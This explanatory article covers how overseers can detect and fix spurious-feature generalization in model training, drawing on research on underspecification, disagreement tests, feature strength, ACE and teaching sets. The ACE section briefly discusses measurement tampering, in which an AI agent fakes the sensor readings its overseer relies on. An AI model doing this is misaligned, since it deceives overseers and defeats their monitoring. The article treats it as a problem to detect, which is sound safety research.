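# How overseers can signal which features a model should generalize from

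## Why training data can leave the intended feature open

A machine learning model gets most of its behaviour from examples. Developers supply inputs with the right answers, or score the model's answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match or score well. The developers then use the model on new inputs and hope that it generalizes, meaning that what it learned in training also produces the right behaviour on those inputs. But a set of examples almost always fits more than one rule, and rules that give the same answers on the examples can give different answers on new inputs.

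A *feature* is any property of an input or a response that a model could base its behaviour on, such as a question's topic, its length or the day it arrived. The *overseer* is whoever produces or controls the training signal, whether a person, a team or an AI system working for them. The *training signal* is everything the overseer supplies for the model to learn from, including examples, labels, preferences, rewards, explanations, instructions and documents. An *intended feature* is one that the overseer wants the model's behaviour to depend on. A *spurious feature* is correlated with the right answer in training but does not make it right.

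### Fifteen rules for one refund policy

Suppose a shop trains an assistant to answer refund requests. The assistant should grant a refund when the item was faulty (f1). In the shop's past cases, the requests about faulty items all happened to come from polite customers (f2), in short messages (f3), on weekdays (f4), and the other requests had none of these features. If we write each request as four digits, with 1 for a feature that is present and 0 for one that is absent, every granted request in the data is 1111 and every refused one is 0000.

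A rule of the form "grant the refund if all of these features are present" can include or omit each of the four features, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible lists. The empty list sets no condition, so it would also grant the 0000 requests, which contradicts the data. The other 15 lists all fit the data, including "faulty", "polite", "short and sent on a weekday", and "faulty and polite".

The 15 rules give different results for new customers. Suppose a rude customer writes a short message on a Tuesday about a kettle that arrived broken (1011). Seven of the rules lead to a refund, and the eight that require politeness do not. If a polite customer sends a similar message about a kettle that works (0111), the eight rules that require a broken kettle lead to a refusal, and the other seven lead to a refund.

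Collecting more cases does not help if they are of the same kind. A million further requests, all 1111 or 0000, would leave all 15 rules standing, because every rule answers every one of them correctly. Nor would a test on held-back cases from the same shop reveal anything, since all 15 would get full marks. (Two well-chosen examples would settle the matter, as the section on the smallest set of examples works out.)

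Fifteen is also a low count because it includes only rules of one form. Four yes-or-no features make 16 possible requests. The data fix the answer to two, and a model free to give any answer to the other 14 could follow any of 2¹⁴, or 16,384, rules. Real inputs allow even more. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that infinitely many functions can match a training set and differ on other inputs.

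Data like these are *underspecified*, meaning they fit several rules that disagree on new inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) applies the word to a whole training pipeline that can return many models with equally strong held-out scores. Such models could behave very differently when deployed in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of clinical risk from health records. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) bases its definition of underspecification on the number of ways to fit the data that give different predictions *out-of-distribution* (on inputs that differ systematically from those in training). For the refund data and the list rules, that number is 15.

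When several rules fit the training data equally well, which one the model learns depends partly on the learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to pick one such rule over the others. This bias comes from design choices such as the architecture, the optimiser and the order of the data. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also lists chance as a factor, for instance in the random numbers from which training starts. An overseer with underspecified data in effect leaves the choice to these factors. The model may still learn the intended rule, but the overseer has no grounds for expecting it to.

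The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where the overseer supplies rewards instead of correct answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if, in every situation that training covers, exactly the same courses of action are optimal for both. The paper proves that training in such an environment can produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, but it does not estimate how often this happens.

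### Partial and complete correlation

In the refund data, faulty items and polite customers always occur together, so the correlation is *complete*. In a *partial* correlation, some training examples have one feature without the other, so the training set already contains some evidence against the spurious rule.

How much that evidence helps depends on the learner. With one added example, a granted request from a rude customer with a faulty item, someone crossing rules off a list could eliminate all eight that mention politeness. A neural network adjusts weights instead, and a large enough one can rely on the spurious feature for most examples while memorizing the exceptions one by one. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reproduced this in simulated data where the spurious feature matched the label in a majority of examples but not in the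 rest. Models with far more parameters than the task needed did well on the majority and poorly on the minority.

A game from Shah and colleagues is a similar example. An agent earned reward for eating apples and lost reward when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. Monsters were almost always around during the first 25 steps. Agents trained only on 25-step episodes kept favouring shields over apples in longer episodes, even after the monsters were gone. The researchers point out that the training data did contain evidence for the right rule, because eating an apple always earned reward and picking up a shield never did. Training on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, fixed the problem.

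Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out the mathematics for preference training, in which the overseer supplies pairs of responses and marks the better one. They assume that the model scores a response by a weighted sum of its features, that training moves the weights only a little, and that the overseer's preferences depend on the intended features alone. With one intended and one spurious feature, their solution for the weight that training adds to the spurious one reduces to

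w = (2/β) · (a·mₛ − r·mᵢ) / (a·b − r²)

All the letters except β describe the difference between the better and the worse response in a pair. The average differences in the intended and spurious features are mᵢ and mₛ, the average squared differences are a and b, and the average product of the two differences is r. β is a setting that limits how far training moves the model. The weight is zero only if the numerator is zero, which requires the better responses' average lead on the spurious feature to be exactly what their average lead on the intended feature would predict.

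The formula describes the limit of infinite data, so the number of pairs does not appear in it. Adding more pairs of the same kind brings the model closer to w, which is generally not zero. If the correlation is complete, the two differences always move in proportion, so a·b equals r² and the denominator is zero. Any split of the weight between the two features then fits the data, as in the refund problem.

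The team's summary, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, reports results from outside the simplified model. A neural network scored about 25% on test pairs with the correlation reversed, well below the 50% expected by chance, and stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, learned to recommend hotels from data in which irrelevant details such as the street number correlated almost perfectly with the hotel's real merits. It chose correctly 92% of the time when that correlation held, 74% when the researchers removed it, and 64% when they reversed it. The language model had therefore learned to use both real merit and the irrelevant details. Such a mixture is easy to miss because the model still gets most answers right.

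Selecting data is enough to create a complete correlation between two features. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) did this deliberately with restaurant reviews, keeping only positive reviews that mention ambiance and negative reviews that do not. Nothing in the resulting 4,038 examples distinguishes mentioning ambiance from approval. Developers can create the same kind of correlation by accident. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that if every example of a task also carries the same persona, such as a political slant, the task and the slant are statistically indistinguishable within that data set.

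An overseer can check any feature they can name by counting the training examples in which that feature doesn't match the right answer. If there are none, further training on that data can favour the intended rule only through the learner's bias. If there are a few, only a test will show whether the model used them. Features that nobody thought to name are harder to check, and the next section covers them.

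### Right labels and wrong labels

Everything so far assumed that the labels were right. The shop granted refunds to people with faulty items and refused the others, but the assistant could still learn to reward politeness. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from misspecification, in which the label or reward is wrong.

In the standard illustration of misgeneralization, recounted in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a video game agent was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin. It learned to run to the end of the level, because doing so had coincided with collecting the coin in training. Shah and colleagues give a more striking case. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. Its training rewards were always correct, but it trained alongside an expert that always followed the right order. When they swapped in a partner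 that took a wrong order, the agent followed it and was penalized repeatedly.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' frequent goblin and gremlin metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. The reward itself was flawed, since in 76.2% of the data sets audited it tended to score answers with those words above answers to the same problem without them. The models also misgeneralized. Although the reward applied only under the Nerdy setting, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion outside that setting.

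An overseer can check whether the labels are wrong or just leave the intended feature open by relabelling a sample of training examples using only that feature. If the new labels differ from the originals, the originals need correcting, and adding more examples labelled the same way will make the problem worse. If the labels match, more careful labelling will not help, and the overseer has to add a different kind of information.

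### Accidental correlations in real post-training data

Post-training turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, using data that developers assemble from many separate collections, such as one for coding, one for refusals and one for mathematics, each with its own style. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn the accidental differences between these chunks along with the intended behaviour. They built a search tool that generates prompts from combinations of simple properties, uses another model to score the replies for a given kind of failure, and then favours the properties that appeared in the worst cases. It found misplaced behaviour in every model they tried, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models from late 2025. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Because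 the tool searches for failures, its hit rates don't show how common they are in ordinary use.

The causes can be traced only where the training data are public, so the team studied Tülu 3, whose developers released all of theirs. Tülu 3 tends to end its solutions to two-part maths problems with the phrase "I hope it is correct". The researchers traced this to a subset of the maths data with over 100,000 examples; 93% of the answers to prompts with parts numbered 1 and 2 contained the phrase. They then retrained models on different mixtures. The phrase never appeared when it had been deleted from all the examples, and its frequency varied with the mixture when it had been deleted from only some. This is a very clear demonstration, partly because the phrase is harmless and has no bearing on whether the answer is right.

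Two other patterns in the data did affect correctness. In one maths collection, 23% of the prompts used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, against 0.07% in the other maths sets, and 65% of the responses called on algebra software that Tülu 3 cannot run. Adding LaTeX to ordinary maths questions, without changing their meaning, made the model call on that software 50% more often and lowered its accuracy, because it made up the software's output.

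In the other finding, which resembles the refund example, about 250 training examples taught a model to reject false premises, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. Every question of this form in those examples contained a false claim. The trained model then wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing such examples reduced the error, and so did adding questions of the same form about true inventions. The model still rejected false claims over 90% of the time throughout these changes.

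The retraining experiments covered supervised fine-tuning (training on written model answers) but not full reinforcement learning. Judging from the released checkpoints, later stages appear to strengthen some of these habits and weaken others, in ways the team could not predict. Larger versions of Tülu 3 also had these habits.

An earlier experiment isolates one such accident, the grammatical structure of a sentence. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) wrote 21,606 training examples from facts in Wikipedia, and gave each kind of fact (a person's birthplace, a book's genre) its own fixed sequence of parts of speech. They trained OLMo-2 models of three sizes on these examples, then tested whether the models could complete the same facts in other wordings. The scores below are the shares of completions that were correct.

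| Model size (parameters) | Training wording | Same structure, opposite meaning | Structure from another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.40 |

Reversing the meaning hardly changed the score, while using a structure from another subject roughly halved it. The experiment's design pushes the models toward relying on structure. To avoid giving the subject away, the researchers used vague wording, in which one thing "has an association" with another, so the structure was one of the few clues to which fact the prompt was meant to elicit. The experiment shows that models of every size tested will use such a clue, but it provides less evidence about how strongly they prefer it to meaning when both are available.

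Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in FlanV2, an existing collection of instruction data. On a sentiment task with synonyms substituted, OLMo-2-7B fell from 0.85 on familiar templates to 0.48 on unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4o fell from 0.69 to 0.36. These figures deserve more caution because the researchers counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording, so part of the fall comes from how they sorted the prompts. Also, only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on FlanV2.

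### Where the missing information can come from

In all these cases the overseer knew that the kettle's condition matters, rather than the customer's manners, but the training signal left this out. The overseer can put this information in four places.

- **The choice of examples.** The shop can include requests in which the features come apart, such as a rude customer with a broken kettle who gets the money back.
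- **Marks on an example.** It can keep the same requests and highlight the words that justify the answer ("arrived with a cracked lid"), or write the reason beside them.
- **Documents about the examples.** It can train the assistant on texts that explain the refund policy before showing it any cases. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values depending on the documents they trained on beforehand.
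- **Instructions attached to the examples.** It can put a line in each training prompt that tells the assistant to decide by the condition of the item.

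## Finding out which features compete and which one the model uses

Before adding any of this information, the overseer needs to know which spurious features compete with the intended one and which of them the model would follow. A *disagreement test* checks the second by using inputs on which the intended feature and a spurious one lead to different answers, so the model's answers show which of the two it used.

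### Running a disagreement test

The overseer takes the first three steps before training and the last one afterwards.

1. List every feature that might go along with the right answer, including dull ones such as length, formatting and where the example came from.
2. Count how many training labels each feature matches.
3. For each feature that matches more labels than chance would explain, write or collect two kinds of new input: some with the intended feature but not the candidate, and some with the candidate but not the intended feature. Keep them out of the training data.
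4. Run the trained model on both kinds and record the results separately.

Suppose a team trains a model to flag replies that contain a false claim, using 500 false replies and 500 true ones (all counts in this example are invented). The team tests three candidates on 200 new replies each.

| Candidate feature | Training labels it matches | False replies without it that the model flags | True replies with it that the model flags |
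|---|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | 970 of 1,000 | 30 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Contains a figure | 1,000 of 1,000 | 92 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Over 100 words | 640 of 1,000 | 95 of 100 | 6 of 100 |

A model that relied only on truth would flag every false reply and no true ones. This model mostly follows tone, so it gets only 30 + 20 = 50 of the 200 replies right in the tone test. It gets 92 + 90 = 182 right in the figures test, so it largely ignores figures, even though nothing in the training data separates figures from falsehood. The counts from step 2 describe only the training data, so they would have pointed to the wrong feature.

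Within each test, the team has to spread the other candidate features evenly across the replies. If the hedged false replies also lacked figures, either the hedging or the lack of figures could have caused a failure.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, score a feature by the share of test inputs on which the model gives the answer the feature calls for. With yes-or-no answers, the scores of the two competing features add up to 1. A score of 0.5 is ambiguous because it can come from a rule that requires both features and so flags no reply with only one, a rule that accepts either feature and so flags every such reply, or a model that answers every input the same way. Reporting results separately for replies with only the first feature and replies with only the second narrows down the explanations. A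 few ordinary examples, in which both features are present or both are absent, distinguish the remaining ones.

A model can fail a test because it prefers the spurious feature or because it can't detect the intended one. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, used control tasks to tell these apart. They fine-tuned each model on data in which only one feature predicted the label, and dropped comparisons involving any feature the model still failed to learn. A control like this takes one extra training run. Writing the test inputs usually takes more work, since each candidate feature needs its own set.

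### Predicting the winner

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) finds that which feature a network uses depends on how reliably the feature indicates the label in training and how easily the network can extract it from the input. A network can use an easy feature over a more reliable one. According to *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), when several features predict the label equally well, networks tend to favour the one that is easiest to decode from the untrained network. An overseer can therefore test how easily each feature can be decoded before training, which takes little compute, to forecast which one the model is likely to use.

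The preference for easy features also persists after a network has learned both an easy and a hard feature. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that classifiers built on top of such a network still relied strongly on the easy feature when both were highly predictive. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar preference in models trained by reward.

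Language models get some of their preferences from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Warstadt and colleagues found that a model called RoBERTa needed far more pretraining text to prefer grammatical features than to detect them. They pretrained 12 versions on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the published version, which had seen about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each version on sentences whose labels fitted both a grammatical feature (such as a main verb ending in "-ing") and a surface feature (such as "the" coming before "a"). Most versions passed the controls for both kinds of feature, but on the disagreement tests only the published version showed any regular preference for grammar, and even that version often followed the surface feature.

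Si and colleagues ran disagreement tests on two GPT-3 models without fine-tuning them. Each prompt contained 16 labelled examples that fitted two rules. In one case, the positive reviews were all about films and the negative ones all about restaurants. The models then labelled 1,200 inputs for which the two rules gave different labels. Both models generally labelled by sentiment rather than by features such as length or punctuation. On tasks that compare two texts, the original GPT-3 tended to use shallow features such as shared words, while a version trained to follow instructions tended to perform the standard task.

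These preferences were hard to override. When the alternative feature was the intended one, the instruction-trained model used it 30.5% of the time on average. Stating the feature in an instruction raised this to 54.7%. Replacing half of the examples with ones that showed which feature to use raised it only to 51.6%, so a strongly biased model can largely ignore clear evidence in its prompt.

Each result from these experiments applied to only one pair of features. Later researchers looked for a single number per feature that would predict the outcome of any pairing. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to sort passages into two classes that differed in two features, such as Spanish code and English prose. They then tested it on the two missing combinations, Spanish prose and English code. They built 663 such pairs from 37 features and trained on each pair in both directions, so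 in this example they also trained the model to separate English code from Spanish prose.

For each contest they measured the model's lean, the log-odds of following feature A over feature B, averaged over the two missing combinations. They then gave every feature a *feature strength* s, chosen so that

lean towards A over B ≈ s(A) − s(B)

Chess ratings predict results in the same way. If A had strength 6 and B had strength 2 (invented values), the expected lean would be 4, or odds of about 55 to 1 for A.

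To check the predictions, the researchers left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the rest and predicted the result for the missing pair. The feature predicted to be stronger won in 92.4% of pairs, and in 96.5% for probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The ranking from fine-tuning also carried over fairly well to four other models, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.92. An overseer could therefore test a new feature against a few features of known strength and estimate how it would do against the others.

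Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were among the weakest features, while the language of the passage was among the strongest. If the lies in a lie detector's training data also differ from the truthful passages in style, the detector will probably learn the style. Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model made all the safety-related features stronger, harmfulness most of all.

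The ranking has exceptions. A model trained to tell confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones followed mood, but with the pairing reversed (confident and sad against hedged and happy), it followed confidence. When two features were similarly strong, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every input the same answer. The strengths for fine-tuning and for probes were only weakly related, so a forecast for one is a poor guide to the other. AI agents did most of the coding and nobody reviewed the code in detail, so I put more weight on the ranking, which recurs across models, than on the exact percentages.

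Measuring strength takes a trial training run for each pairing. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict unwanted behaviour with no training at all. They used data that look harmless but shift a model's preferences, for instance towards pandas. Their method runs the untrained model over the data and averages its internal state at the last word of each example, which gives a vector h for each layer. It then adds a multiple of h to the model's internal state a while the model answers test questions:

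new state = a + α·h

The share of answers that name the target is the prediction. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, in per cent:

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The method took about 450 seconds of GPU time, compared with 1,708 to 2,519 for fine-tuning, and it detected shifts that a keyword search and GPT-4o both missed. But it badly underestimated the Reagan effect and got the direction wrong for New York. The researchers also tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. An overseer who has not yet trained the model cannot choose α this way, and the choice can change the prediction a lot. In one Reagan run based on eight examples, the prediction was 21% at α = 2 and 2.4% at α = 3.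 A predicted rise is a reason to look closer, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the data are safe. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and someone has to decide which preferences to count.

### Features that nobody has listed

A language model can list the candidate features. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), it reads training texts without their labels and writes each suspected pattern as a line of code that returns true or false.

 

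The program keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in both halves of the data. It then has a second language model edit each pattern out of real examples without changing their meaning, and measures whether the classifier's prediction changes.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied this method to two models trained on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa on six, so an overseer has to repeat the test for each model. On a sentiment task, the edits showed that the classifier used none of the suspected patterns. The method finds only surface patterns that can be written in a line of code. Its edits also often remove several patterns at once, which makes it harder to tell which of them changed the prediction.

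*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* describes a method that needs no list. The method fine-tunes the model once and finds the direction in which each layer's weights changed most. The reasoning is that a persona shared by every example pushes the weights the same way each time, while a varied task pushes them in many directions. The method then fine-tunes the original model again, blocking changes along that direction. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write insecure code, this removed all the misaligned answers to unrelated questions and kept 98% of the task performance. The method relies on the spurious factor having a stronger and more uniform effect than the task. If the intended feature is the more uniform one, the method could block it instead, so someone still has to inspect the direction it finds.

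Another approach is to find informative inputs without naming the feature, and ask the overseer to label them. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) trained image models on a small labelled set, requested labels for the inputs on which the model was least confident, and retrained. One of their data sets, Waterbirds, shows land birds and waterbirds against land or water. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. The method selected many of the mismatched images, although nobody had marked them. Accuracy was 11 percentage points higher than with randomly chosen images, and the method matched the final accuracy of random selection with a fifth of the labels. Gains on three other data sets were smaller, from 1 to 9 points. Models without pretraining gained nothing or got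 worse.

This works only if the model is uncertain on the informative inputs. In the later feature-strength experiments, the fine-tuned models followed the stronger feature with great confidence on the inputs that would have exposed the problem, which suggests that a model often won't be uncertain on them when the correlation is complete.

An older approach compares rules directly. An algorithm that Cohn and colleagues published in 1994 has the overseer label an input only if two rules that fit all the labels so far disagree on it. The number of labels needed depends on the disagreement coefficient, which *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) defines using the rules that differ from the right one on at most a share r of inputs. The share of inputs on which at least two of these rules disagree is divided by r, and the coefficient is the largest such ratio for any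 r above the error the overseer will accept. For example, if rules with up to 1% error disagree with one another on 5% of inputs, the ratio at that point is 5. When the coefficient is low, each label rules out many of the remaining rules.

Nobody can list all the rules that a neural network might learn, but researchers can train networks to learn a few different ones. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) do this in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* for features that are completely correlated in the labelled data. They add unlabelled inputs from new conditions, in which the features sometimes indicate different answers, and train two classifiers together. Below, ℓ₁(y) and ℓ₂(y) are the first and second classifiers' losses for answer y, where a classifier's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives that answer.

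1. On the labelled examples, both classifiers learn the given label. The loss L_S is the average of ℓ₁(y) + ℓ₂(y).
2. For each unlabelled input, ACE computes the probability that the first classifier answers 0 and the second 1, which is p₁(0)·p₂(1), and the probability of the reverse, p₁(1)·p₂(0).
3. For each of these two patterns, it selects the k inputs with the highest probability. The overseer sets k by assuming a minimum *mix rate*, the share of unlabelled inputs on which the features disagree. With 64 inputs and a minimum of 0.5, split evenly between the patterns, k is 16.
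4. On the selected inputs, ACE treats the disagreement as if it were the right answer. The loss L_T is the average of ℓ₁(0) + ℓ₂(1) over the first group plus the average of ℓ₁(1) + ℓ₂(0) over the second.
5. ACE adjusts both classifiers to reduce L_S + λ·L_T, where λ sets the weight of the disagreement, and then selects inputs again. The assumed minimum starts at 0 and rises during training.

The classifiers therefore come to disagree more confidently on inputs where their predictions already tend to differ, but can still agree on other inputs. The overseer can then label a few inputs on which they disagree and keep the classifier that gets them right.

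Two earlier methods also train classifiers to differ. D-BAT pushes them to disagree on every unlabelled input, and DivDis pushes their answers to be statistically independent. On the standard Waterbirds data, where the correlation is partial, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Method | Bird type | Background | Bird type, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
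| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, minimum 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, minimum 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

The worst group is the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. With a minimum of 0.5, ACE learned both concepts well from bird labels alone. But the researchers used the true test labels to decide which classifier matched which concept, so the results don't show how many labels an overseer would need.

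ACE's performance depends heavily on the assumed minimum. Across six data sets with complete correlations, ACE with a minimum of 0.5 did best when the features disagreed on at least half of the unlabelled inputs, and poorly when they disagreed on fewer. Daniels and colleagues suggest choosing the highest minimum that does not noticeably raise the loss on held-out data, but they knew the right answers when they set the threshold for "noticeably".

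They also tried ACE on measurement tampering, where an AI agent may fake the sensor readings that an overseer relies on. The labelled examples had trustworthy readings, but some of the unlabelled examples had faked ones. On one benchmark ACE came within one percentage point of the best specialised detector, and on another it beat the simpler baselines but not that detector. The specialised detector learns from failed tampering attempts, in which some readings contradict others. ACE does not need such examples, which would help against an agent that never produces contradictory readings.

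### What a passed test leaves open

A disagreement test covers only the features that a person or method has proposed. ACE widens the search, but its experiments trained only two classifiers, so a third competing feature could go unnoticed. The two classifiers can also disagree over something irrelevant, as long as both still fit the labelled data.

A pass also applies only to inputs like those in the test. If a model makes no errors on 300 randomly drawn test inputs, the overseer can be about 95% confident that its error rate on inputs of that kind is below 1%. That bound doesn't cover longer inputs, other languages or a different task, where the model may rely on the spurious feature. Warstadt and colleagues partly guarded against this by building their test sentences from different templates than the training sentences. An overseer can similarly draw test inputs from several sources.

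The result also applies only to the trained model that was tested. In the feature-strength experiments, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which of two closely matched features the model used. The overseer should therefore keep the test sets and use them again after every round of training.

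## The smallest set of examples that settles a rule

Overseers can test a trained model on inputs where two features predict different answers. They can also add these inputs, correctly labeled, to the training data to rule out the spurious feature beforehand. Learning theorists have worked out the smallest number of such examples a teacher needs, under assumptions that hold for some simple learners but only loosely for large networks.

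Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, start with a set of possible inputs and a class C of rules, each of which answers yes or no to every input. The teacher knows the right rule, c, and shows the learner some inputs with their right labels. The learner may hold any rule in C that agrees with all of those labels. A *teaching set* for c is a set of labelled examples that c fits and no other rule in C fits. The *teaching dimension* of the class is the size of the smallest teaching set for the rule that is hardest to teach:

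TD(c) = size of the smallest teaching set for c

TD(C) = largest TD(c) of any rule c in C

The definition requires every learner that fits the examples to end up with the right rule. Otherwise, teacher and learner could agree on a code in which showing the fifth input means "the fifth rule", regardless of that input's label. The requirement also suits an overseer who doesn't know the learner's inductive bias, because a teaching set works whatever the bias is, provided that the learner fits the data and C contains every rule it could learn.

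### Two examples for the refund policy

In the shop's refund data, a faulty item (f1) always came with a polite customer (f2), a short message (f3) and a weekday (f4). That left 15 possible lists of required features, which two examples reduce to one.

- **1000, refund.** A rude customer writes a long message on a Sunday about a broken kettle and gets the money back. Every list that requires politeness, a short message or a weekday would refuse, so this example eliminates 14 of the 16 possible lists. Only "faulty" and the empty list remain.
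- **0000, no refund.** The empty list would grant this request, so only "faulty" remains.

The shop already has plenty of 0000 cases, so it needs just one new kind of case. If it had no cases, one example would not be enough, because a granted request never rules out the empty list and a refused one never rules out a longer list that includes "faulty".

The smallest set depends on which rules the learner can represent. Neither example involves a polite customer, so a learner that can also use "or" could settle on "faulty or polite". A refused request from a polite customer with a working kettle (0111) would eliminate that rule. If the learner can represent any rule, the teacher has to label all 16 possible requests, because omitting one would leave two rules that differ only on that request.

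### Why each relevant feature needs its own example

A policy can also require that a feature is absent, for instance that the customer did not buy the item over a year ago. Goldman and Kearns therefore study *conjunctions*, rules that answer yes exactly when every condition on a list holds, where each condition requires one feature to be present or requires it to be absent. A feature is relevant if the rule has a condition on it. With n features (at least two), of which r are relevant, the smallest teaching set for a conjunction has

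min(r + 2, n + 1)

examples. The teaching dimension of the whole class is n + 1, which the formula gives when at most one feature is irrelevant.

The proof has two halves. This procedure shows that r + 2 examples are enough:

1. Show an input that the right rule accepts. Then show a second one with the same relevant features and the opposite value of every irrelevant feature. A rule that fits both cannot have a condition on a reversed feature, because one of the two inputs would violate it. On each relevant feature the two inputs agree, so the only condition that fits is the right one. The remaining rules are the right rule and shortened versions of it.
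2. For each relevant feature, copy one of the accepted inputs, reverse that feature alone and label the result "no". A shortened rule that has no condition on this feature would accept the copy, so the example eliminates it. After r such examples, only the full rule remains.

If every feature is relevant, the two accepted inputs are identical, so one of them is enough and the total is n + 1.

The other half shows that a smaller set always leaves a second rule standing.

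- **Too few accepted inputs.** Suppose that some feature is irrelevant and the set contains only one accepted input. Add to the right rule a condition that this feature must have the value it has in that input. The longer rule still accepts the input, and it rejects everything that the right rule rejects, so it fits too. With no accepted input at all, either value would do.
- **Too few rejected inputs.** Suppose the set contains fewer than r rejected inputs. Each violates at least one condition of the right rule. Pick one violated condition for each input and make a rule from those alone. It rejects all of these inputs and accepts every accepted one, but it has fewer than r conditions.
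- **Every feature relevant.** The previous argument requires n rejected inputs, and one accepted input brings the total to n + 1. A set with no accepted input would have to contain all of the other 2ⁿ − 1 inputs, because each of them is the only input that some other rule in the class accepts. That is never fewer than n + 1.

Goldman and Kearns illustrate the procedure with five features. In the shop's version of their example, the digits stand for an item bought over a year ago, a fault, a polite customer, a short message and a receipt. The policy is to refund faulty items that come with a receipt, unless the customer bought them over a year ago. Each feature can be required, forbidden or ignored, which gives 3⁵ = 243 conjunctions.

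| Example | Label | What it establishes | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01001 | yes | No condition can contradict these values | 32 |
| 01111 | yes | Politeness and length don't matter | 8 |
| 11001 | no | The purchase must be recent | 4 |
| 00001 | no | The item must be faulty | 2 |
| 01000 | no | The customer must have a receipt | 1 |

Each refused request forms a *minimal pair* with the first granted one, differing from it in only one feature. Each relevant feature needs its own minimal pair, but two granted requests that differ in every irrelevant feature are enough to rule out all the irrelevant ones, however many there are. If 3 features out of 100 matter, five examples are enough, two granted and three refused.

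The teacher's knowledge saves the most work in choosing the second accepted input. Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, point out that a learner choosing its own questions can't safely reverse several features at once, since a "no" would not reveal which one caused it. For six features, they calculate that such a learner may need between 10 and 64 questions, while a teacher never needs more than 7 examples. If the examples are random, a standard bound gives 96, and those provide only a 95% chance of a rule with at most 10% error.

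A set this small settles the rule only under two conditions. First, the accepted inputs must differ in every irrelevant feature, including dull ones such as language. If both messages are in English, the learner could still conclude that refunds depend on the language. Second, the learner must consider only conjunctions. Otherwise, it might grant refunds for faulty items only "if the message is short and polite or long and rude". That rule fits 1111, 1000 and 0000, but it would deny a refund to a polite customer who writes a long message about a broken kettle. A few more granted requests, with the irrelevant features combined in different ways, would eliminate it.

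Many real policies also have alternatives, such as "refund if the item is faulty and the customer has a receipt, or if the shop sent the wrong item". Goldman and Kearns teach each alternative separately, with every feature outside it absent so that the other alternatives cannot apply. If no condition requires a feature to be absent, this takes at most one example per condition and one per alternative, or five for this policy. But the learner must know that there are only two alternatives. All five examples involve rude customers, so a learner that allowed a third alternative could add "or the customer is polite" without contradicting any of them.

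### Finding the smallest set

Call every rule in the class except the right one a rival. A teaching set must contain, for each rival, at least one example that the rival gets wrong. Each possible input therefore covers some of the rivals, and the teacher has to cover all of them with as few inputs as possible. This is the *set cover* problem. In the refund example, with lists of required features, there are 15 rivals:

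| Request | Right answer | Rivals that get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | refund | 14 |
| 0111 | no refund | 8 |
| 0000 | no refund | 1 |
| 1111 | refund | 0 |

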